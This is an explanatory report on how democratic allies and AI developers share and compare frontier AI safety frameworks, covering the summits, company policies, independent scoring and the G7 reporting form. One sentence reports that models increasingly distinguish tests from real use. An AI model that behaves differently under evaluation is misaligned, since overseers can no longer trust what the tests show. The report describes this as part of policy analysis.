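# How democratic allies share frontier AI safety frameworks, and where their approaches diverge

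## What safety frameworks are and what governments can share

A frontier AI safety framework is a written policy in which a company that builds highly capable AI models states which severe risks it tests for, which test results it would treat as dangerous, and what it will do if it gets them. Companies began publishing these policies in 2023, the same year governments held their first summit on the risks of advanced AI. Several governments have founded AI institutes, which are public bodies that study and test the strongest models. Most of these institutes have no regulatory power.

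Few governments can do this work alone, because few have a leading developer at home. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure under American and Chinese control. If the Canadian, Japanese or German government wants to know whether a new American model could help someone attack a power grid, it depends heavily on what the company or the US government will share. American companies also sell in countries that have their own rules. Since 2023, the allies have therefore tried to agree on how to describe these models, test them and keep them within safe limits, with only partial success.

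### Frontier AI and safety frameworks

"Frontier AI" is a relative term. Sixteen companies that made safety pledges in Seoul in May 2024 applied it to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The full wording is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "particularly capable general-purpose AI". Neither definition includes a number, and a model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next. Lawmakers need a firmer definition, so they often use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Computation is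 only a stand-in for ability, but a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

Frameworks mostly consist of what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments. If a model reaches a level of dangerous ability that the developer named in advance (a capability threshold), the developer takes measures that it also named in advance. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. A typical framework covers evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do), capability thresholds, protection of the model against theft, and responses ranging from restricting access to pausing development. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously.

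### One rule from start to finish

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It starts with threat modelling, which means working out how the harm would come about. Its biologists conclude that a novice with a web browser usually fails at growing and handling the organism, and that patient troubleshooting advice would get many novices past that stage. This gives the developer a specific risk it can test for.

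The developer recruits 60 volunteers with no laboratory training and asks each to write a plan for growing a harmless stand-in organism. All of them may use the web, and 30 may also use a version of the model with its refusals switched off, because the trial is meant to measure what the model can do at its most helpful. Outside experts grade the plans without knowing which volunteers had the model. The developer sets its capability threshold before anyone sees the grades. The model counts as dangerous if the volunteers who had it succeed at least twice as often as those who did not. Six of the 30 volunteers with only the web write a workable plan (20%), compared with 13 of the 30 who also had the model (43%). The second rate is about 2.2 times the first, so the model has crossed the threshold.

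The "then" half of the rule now applies. The developer tightens security around the model's weights, the learned numbers it runs on, because a thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards. It adds filters that block dangerous questions, vets customers who need to ask them, and monitors use in real time. Then a red team, a group assigned to attack the system, tries to get the same help from the protected version. If the team succeeds, the developer does not release the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, real frameworks commonly require this second check, an analysis of the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place.

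Almost every number in the rule is a debatable choice. With 30 people in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap between them runs from less than one percentage point to about 46, so the developer cannot tell whether the effect is trivial or enormous. There is also no obvious reason to set the threshold at twice the success rate rather than one and a half times. Real frameworks have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues note that, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, they typically contain no explicit quantitative limit on risk. During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. Developers may find it harder to notice when they have wrongly judged a model safe, because models now more commonly distinguish tests from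 real use, which makes a reassuring result less reliable.

### Five things to share

A government could share each piece of that rule with another government, including pieces it gets from a developer. The table lists the pieces in order of increasing commitment.

| What they share | Example, using the imaginary rule |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Two governments agree on what "untrained person" and "capability threshold" mean. |
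| Test methods | One AI institute gives another the volunteers' task and the experts' marking guide. |
| Test results | The institute also passes on the scores, 13 in 30 against 6 in 30. |
| Access to models | The developer lets the second institute run the trial itself before release. |
| Legal obligations | Both countries' laws require developers to run such trials and report the outcome. |

Governments share vocabulary most widely because they lose little by sharing it; the Seoul definition of frontier AI is an example. Sharing test methods is riskier, because questions that become public can end up in a model's training data and inflate its later scores. Governments still share some of them. At a summit in India in February 2026, they recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", which Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* describes as a voluntary pool of tools, benchmarks and good practice.

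Evaluation results are even more sensitive. A detailed account of how a model failed can help people misuse it and may expose trade secrets. The companies at Seoul kept an exemption from publishing in both cases but agreed to share the fuller detail privately with "trusted actors". According to the text in AGORA, these include their home governments, meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. For most leading developers outside China, that is the US government, and other governments have no comparable claim. In *Allies and partners*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Scott and Pan (2026) urged the United States and Britain to share their evaluation results with other countries, which suggests that the two do not already do so routinely.

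Access requires the most from the developer, which has to let outsiders handle an unreleased product. It also gives an institute the most independence, since the institute can check scores itself. Bengio and colleagues point out that red teams often miss flaws when their access is limited. Legal obligations come last because a government or company can drop a promise far more easily than a statute. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, both require companies to share information about risks in some circumstances.

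The steps are ordered by how much they commit a government, not by how useful they are, and governments can skip steps. For example, a parliament can regulate a model that none of its officials has tested.

### Who the allies are

There is no official list of democratic allies, but four overlapping groups account for most of the activity. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU has 27 member states and is the only one of the four that can make law that binds its members. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects AI institutes and similar offices. Its founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada,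 the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The declaration that leaders adopted at Seoul in May 2024 may be the closest thing to a list of the allies. Its eleven parties are the seven G7 members, the EU, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024).

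"Democratic" fits these groups loosely. Singapore belongs to both the Network and the Seoul eleven, though one party has governed it since 1959 and political scientists often hesitate to call it a full democracy. The word does not fit the wider gatherings, since China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed the first summit's declaration and have all nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*.

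### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The first summit was held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its British hosts limited it to about 100 people from 30 countries and to the subject of safety. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, counted 29 signatories to the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments agreed that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. The Seoul summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced the eleven-party declaration and, separately, the promise by sixteen companies to publish safety frameworks.

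The Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. The French government had replaced "safety" in the title with "action", by which it largely meant adoption and investment. The closing statement dealt with the public interest and narrowing digital divides (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). By CSIS's count, 61 countries and regional blocs signed it, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

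Vice President JD Vance gave the American case in a speech, telling the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, insisted that AI stay free of "ideological bias", and complained about the costs that the EU's privacy and online-content laws put on small firms (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Little of this was about the statement itself, which contained no regulations. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

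The British government said that it agreed with much of the declaration but complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address the harder questions of national security. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a spokesperson denied that Britain was following Washington, saying, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". Britain did sign other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Taken at their word, the two governments refused for nearly opposite reasons, since the Americans saw too much global governance in the statement and the British thought it was too vague to be useful. Within days, Britain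 renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Both countries signed a year later in New Delhi, at the summit of 16 to 20 February 2026. ThePrint (2026) also named China, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the signatories. Nolan counted 88 countries and international organisations; the copy of the declaration on Vikaspedia, an Indian information portal, lists 91. The United States still opposed centralised oversight of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected it in a speech at the summit and invited other countries to build on American technology. The declaration was compatible with that position. Its passage on security favours "industry-led voluntary measures", and it describes nearly every initiative it mentions as "voluntary". So many governments could probably sign because the declaration required so little of them.

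Companies made two voluntary commitments of their own in New Delhi, to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that existing evaluations neglect. The second is only marginally related to safety testing. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that the official outcome included none of it.

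The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

### A shared assessment that binds nobody

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report, which has kept to its original purpose better than the summits have. The *International AI Safety Report* first appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris meeting. Two shorter updates followed that year because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report, and the second full edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research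 institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. A writing team drafted it, and outside specialists read the early chapters. A consolidated draft then went to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers weighed the comments but kept full discretion over the text. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The writers' independence makes it easier for rival states to take part, but it also means that no government has agreed to anything in the report. The writers make no policy recommendations, and governments can nominate experts and welcome the findings without changing their policies.

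The panel's list for 2026 includes China, the EU, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. The United States, whose government has the best access to the leading developers, had no nominee on the panel. Americans still contributed to the work. Researchers at Stanford and MIT were among the writers, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers.

Bengio and colleagues organise their report around what they call the evidence dilemma. Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. Shared evidence is meant to make this choice easier, but there is little of it on safety frameworks. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies follow their own frameworks, partly because there is no standard external audit and companies publish little. Bengio and colleagues found that policymakers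 have limited access to information about how developers test their models and how well the safeguards work. A synthesis of existing research cannot fill this gap, because the companies and the few institutes they give access to hold the missing evidence.

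## The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

Because companies hold most of the evidence about frontier models, governments began by asking them for public promises. Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit. The sixteen original signatories were a more mixed group than the eleven parties to the Seoul Declaration. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as Cohere of Canada, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. The British government was still adding names to its list in February 2025, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, puts the total at 20.

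### What the companies promised

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company had to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, describe how it would tell whether a model had reached them, and explain what it would do if one had. AGORA lists managing risk in this way as one of three outcomes, along with accountability inside the company and openness towards outsiders.

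The strongest promise, highlighted in Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, was not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not mitigate the risks. How much this promise restricts a company depends on its risk threshold, which each company sets for itself. A company with a very high threshold could keep the promise without changing anything it does.

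Nobody enforces the commitments, and a company that missed the deadline faced no penalty. There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. At Bletchley, four large developers had agreed to open their systems to pre-deployment testing, but by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given the British institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The British technology ministry said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough and when the ministry would push for mandatory ones.

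In a separate statement at Seoul, 27 countries and the EU stated an ambition to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, with proposals due before the French summit, as the law firm Freshfields noted. Shared thresholds would have limited the companies' freedom to choose their own, but the closing statement in Paris contained none. Governments returned to the idea in autumn 2026, when the Paris Declaration promised a common framework.

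The companies did somewhat better. By late 2025, twelve had published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The other eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including IBM and Europe's best-known developer, Mistral. Anthropic had published its first framework in September 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. The Seoul commitments put pressure on the companies that had no framework.

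### Three frameworks on biological weapons

The leading developers are easiest to compare on biological weapons, since all three of the best-known frameworks cover them. The current versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July; Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April; and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying to new models in September 2026. Each has a lower and an upper level of danger.

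| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | The model gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | A "tracked" level, at which the risk is significant |
| Upper level | The model stands in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need for a new kind of weapon | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human help | A "critical" level, meaning the smallest set of abilities that could lead to severe harm by a foreseeable route |
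| Evidence | Test results and arguments, which the company publishes in a Risk Report every three to six months | Evaluations before release and during development | "Early warning" evaluations, with an alert threshold ahead of the critical level |
| Response at the upper level | At least the current protections, over a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers | A halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Protections and a written safety case, until the company judges the remaining risk acceptable |
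| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |

None of the three contains a number like the doubled success rate in the earlier hypothetical rule. Given that trial's result of 43% against 20%, OpenAI would have to decide whether the difference is "meaningful", and Anthropic would have to decide whether the help is "significant".

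The trial's design would also cause problems. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, so volunteers using today's web, with AI answers built into its search engines, would make a poor control group. Anthropic's lower threshold involves both making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, and a written plan for growing an organism is only a small part of that. Google would compare the result with its alert threshold. If the model had reached that threshold but still seemed far from the critical level, Google's response could include changing the threshold. Three careful safety teams could therefore follow their own companies' rules and still reach different conclusions from the same result.

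The companies differ most in how they respond at the upper level. Suppose a model can guide a well-funded team of recent PhDs through the design of a new pathogen, work that would otherwise take a world-class specialist. OpenAI would probably call this Critical and would have to stop developing the model until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. Anthropic promises much less. It would extend its existing protections to cover the most likely routes to such a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers. Those protections include filters on dangerous questions and answers, vetting of trusted users and defences against theft.

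Anthropic does say that safety here would require developers to show that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model. That would probably mean security close to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. But Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry, and says of its industry-wide recommendations in general that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

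The three are much closer on who decides, since each company makes the decision itself. Anthropic adds some checks from outside management. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must send each Risk Report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of shareholders that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must both approve if Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. At OpenAI, leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those leaders.

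No company gives a government a veto. Google says it "may engage" governments where appropriate. OpenAI says it would consult "appropriate US government actors" if a model could help with nuclear or radiological weapons, because the subject involves classified information. OpenAI does not mention allied governments there, although such a weapon could threaten their citizens too.

### What the companies loosened and tightened

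All three have revised their frameworks since first publishing them, and the direction is mixed. Anthropic's revisions are the best documented, because the company publishes old versions and gives reasons for each change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, recounts that in the first version Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted to small lapses in the framework's first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The new version lengthened the interval between full rounds from three months to six, because Anthropic believed that rushing made evaluations worse.

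Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks everyone should do. Its reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to plan for.

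Anthropic has replaced its old unconditional promise with conditional ones. It will delay a model that could automate AI research if the company has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short. In less clear-cut situations, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

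The same rewrite made Anthropic disclose more. It introduced the Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has more than 60 pages on misaligned models alone. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request an outside review of a report and to approve the reviewers. Since July the company has had to disclose every redaction in the public version. But the July revision also reduced internal access to fully unredacted reports, which now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

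OpenAI loosened its framework earlier, in April 2025. Until then, it had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision let OpenAI release "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and that the company said it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also moved political manipulation from the framework to its terms of service.

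Google's latest revision, by contrast, mostly tightens its framework. It adds tracked levels that start assessment and mitigation sooner. Google also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. But Google considers what other public models can do when judging whether a risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if those models are just as capable and have few protections.

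All three developers now have a clause about rivals. Each clause is reasonable on its own, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. Together, though, the clauses could ratchet safeguards down. One company could release a poorly protected model, a second could cite it to justify its own release, and a third could cite both. Anthropic's extra approvals may slow this process, but no company can stop it alone. Governments could, in principle, stop it by agreeing to hold all the companies to the same minimum standard.

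### The first model to reach OpenAI's top level

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule for the first time, because of the risk of cyberattack. A model counts as Critical for this risk if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its coming model, Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released the model to the public with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

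The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI halted only some of its work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports a two-week pause in one kind of training on the latest models the company meant to release. The largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under the strictest security rules, but much of it waited until OpenAI had moved it to safer systems. OpenAI said it slowed down because of Astra's abilities and an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

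This was a real sacrifice, which suggests that the framework influenced what the company did. The case also shows how much a rule depends on who fills in the details. OpenAI wrote the framework in 2025 without defining the Critical safeguards. It drew them up when the product was already finished or nearly finished, and went from "cannot rule out" to public release in 27 days. Outsiders have little basis for judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

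Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the same ability would not have crossed one. But on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The policy lets Anthropic pause at its discretion, and on 2 December the company still listed the policy's July version as current. The two companies' most visible acts of restraint in 2026 thus came about differently, and another government could not have predicted Anthropic's pause from a list of its thresholds.

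### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers have tried to narrow such differences through their own association, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It has workstreams on biology, cyberattacks, nuclear risks, security and the frameworks.

The Frontier Model Forum began its work on frameworks in 2024 by describing their common elements, such as ways of identifying risks, thresholds, mitigations and governance. Its 2025 technical report, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, examined in more detail how developers categorize risks and decide where to set thresholds. This work gives members a common vocabulary for discussing thresholds, but each member still decides how much help to a would-be attacker is too much.

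The Forum's information-sharing agreement, announced in March 2025, is closer to a substantive exchange. It covers vulnerabilities, such as a new way of getting round a model's safeguards; threats, such as an attempt to break into a developer's systems or tamper with a model; and "capabilities of concern", the Forum's term for abilities that could lead to large-scale harm. Sharing this information is useful because a trick that defeats one company's filters will often work on another's.

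Governments are not parties to the agreement, and it gives them no right to see what the companies exchange. It also does not help developers outside the Forum, whose six members at the time were all American. A Canadian or French company that signed the Seoul commitments could publish a framework and still not hear about a weakness that the largest developers had already discussed among themselves.

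### How the frameworks score

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, covering how companies identify risks, analyse them, treat them and govern the whole process. For each company, they gave a score on every criterion, with a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

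The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best existing practice on every criterion. The ceiling for the twelve frameworks was 54%, so a company with the median score could triple its score by adopting practices that other companies already use.

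| Part of risk management | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its threshold relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most included almost nothing about looking for risks they had not already thought of. Companies often qualified their promises about important steps, including a pause in development, with phrases like "may consider". Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

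There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the exact percentages. The study grades documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. It checks whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. The benchmark is also partly SaferAI's own work, since Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, was lead author of the paper that proposed it. The study predates the 2026 revisions, so Anthropic's 34% is for a policy the company has since rewritten. A new score might be higher or lower, because the rewrite weakened the promise to pause but added reports and outside review.

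### Have the frameworks converged?

The frameworks have converged to some extent in the topics they cover, but less in the measures that would constrain a company. METR found that all twelve address accountability and how the company will update its policy. Nine specify how often the company will run evaluations, eight describe conditions for halting development, and seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Anthropic's framework is one of the eight, though its firm promises to delay now apply only in particular competitive situations.

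The three leading developers do not even track the same risks.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Under research | Threshold |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Large-scale manipulation | No threshold | Left to terms of service | Threshold |
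| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |

Even when two companies track the same capability, their thresholds can differ widely. For automated AI research, OpenAI's top level includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the overall rate of progress that plausibly comes from automation, or models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost. A year of fast progress might therefore meet one company's threshold but not the other's.

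Legal requirements may be aligning the companies' risk categories faster than the companies did on their own. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The document lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories, a year after the company dropped that category from its main framework.

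Developers answer the charge of inconsistency with a serious argument, that nobody yet knows enough to set common thresholds. Anthropic writes that detailed lists of controls for future models proved "overly rigid", and that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a line. Google says its assessments will often be partly subjective while the science is still developing. If that is right, variety has some value, because companies can try different approaches and copy what works. Thresholds set by governments in 2024 might well have locked in tests that are useless now. Companies already borrow from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

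The immaturity of the science would be a better defence of some gaps than of others. In SaferAI's ratings, risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, at 39%, as one would expect if even the best companies were struggling with the science. Governance has the highest ceiling and the widest gap between ceiling and median. Naming an executive responsible for risk, or letting auditors check whether the company followed its own policy, requires no advance in biology or computer science, and other industries have done both for decades.

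Anthropic itself accepts that variety has a drawback, since one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". To address this, it would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. If national regulators take on that role, it wants countries to harmonise their rules, including the standard of evidence, so that they do not compete by lowering their requirements.

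## The G7 Hiroshima Process and the matching of national guidance

The G7 tried to set common expectations for AI developers before any company signed the Seoul commitments. Its leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, they welcomed a set of guiding principles and a longer code of conduct that turns the principles into actions (G7, 2023). Ministers completed the package that December, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call it the first of its kind that the G7's democratic leaders had agreed on.

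### Eleven actions for developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions. Developers should test for risks before release and watch for misuse afterwards. They should publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, disclose their risk policies and protect model weights from thieves and insiders. The other actions are to label AI-generated content, fund safety research, work on problems such as climate change and disease, support technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

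The code covers much more than the companies' safety frameworks. Its list of risks includes biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, but also bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. It has no capability thresholds. Under the code, developers should not build or release systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it provides no test for what counts as substantial.

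Under Action 4 of the code, developers should share evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities with other organisations, including public authorities "as appropriate". Allied governments without a leading developer at home would gain a lot if companies did this routinely, but the code does not specify which authorities should get the information, or when.

The G7's code of conduct is voluntary, and the G7 accepted from the start that "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches" to it. This made agreement possible because the EU, Japan and the United States could each keep their existing approach. In October 2023 the EU was finishing a binding law, Japan preferred guidance, and the United States had no general AI statute.

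### The reporting form

The G7 also promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations follow it. Ministers gave this job to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies. The OECD ran a trial in 2024, described in the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The resulting reporting framework, a questionnaire, opened on 7 February 2025. The original version had 39 questions in seven sections. A guide for participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), matches each section to the code. The first section, on identifying risks, corresponds to Actions 1, 4, 6 and 10.

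The OECD publishes every report in full on its website but does not check whether the contents are true. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff confirm that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. The OECD now warns readers that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. Under the pilot rules, it could remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving false information or acting against its own report, but it would probably rely on others to identify such cases.

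On 28 May 2026, a few weeks before the G7 leaders met at Evian, the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of its reporting form. The new form combines tick-boxes with written answers, separates model developers from the companies that use their models, and adds questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD also wanted to make reporting easier for small firms.

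### Who has reported

By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 of them in 2025 and 35 in 2026.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Countries outside the G7 | 5 | 5 |

Most of the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of the new form. No British organisation has filed a report, although the British government has been among the most active on AI safety. Participants are expected to update their reports every year, but more than a third of those from 2025, including the Japanese investor and telecoms group SoftBank, had not filed again by the end of November 2026.

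OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere all filed in 2026. Mistral, which had no published safety framework in late 2025, pledged in May to submit a report but was not yet on the list. Most of the other participants do not build frontier models. They include the Paris transport operator RATP, a legal research company and a preparatory school in South Korea. Their reports may be useful to their customers, but the total of 60 is a poor measure of how much the allies know about the most dangerous systems.

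### One question, two answers

The first question on the original form asks how the organisation defines or sorts AI risks, including any it would call "unreasonable". The OECD published OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers nine minutes apart on 15 April 2025.

| | OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) | Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) |
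|---|---|---|
| Length | Several paragraphs and two lists | One sentence |
| How it classifies risks | By type, likelihood and impact, plus the capability levels in its safety framework | No answer on the form; it refers readers to a section of its own Transparency Hub |
| What counts as unreasonable | A risk "above tolerance", which requires redesign, escalation or avoidance | No answer on the form |
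| Areas of concern | Eight, from help with biological attacks to unfair treatment of some users | No answer on the form |

These answers do not show whether the two companies would call the same risk unreasonable. OpenAI gave a much fuller answer but did not state its risk tolerance. Anthropic may well have had more detail on its website, but a company can rewrite its website at any time, so a reader who follows the link later may find a different answer.

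The two companies both answered "yes" to another question, whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. Neither had to say how many reports it receives or what it changed because of one. Version 2.0 has more questions with fixed answers, which makes companies easier to compare, but most of the useful information still has to come from the written parts.

### What analysts found in the reports

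This pair of answers is fairly typical of the first round. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 reports of 9 to 60 pages for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Washington research organisations. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on models. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links.

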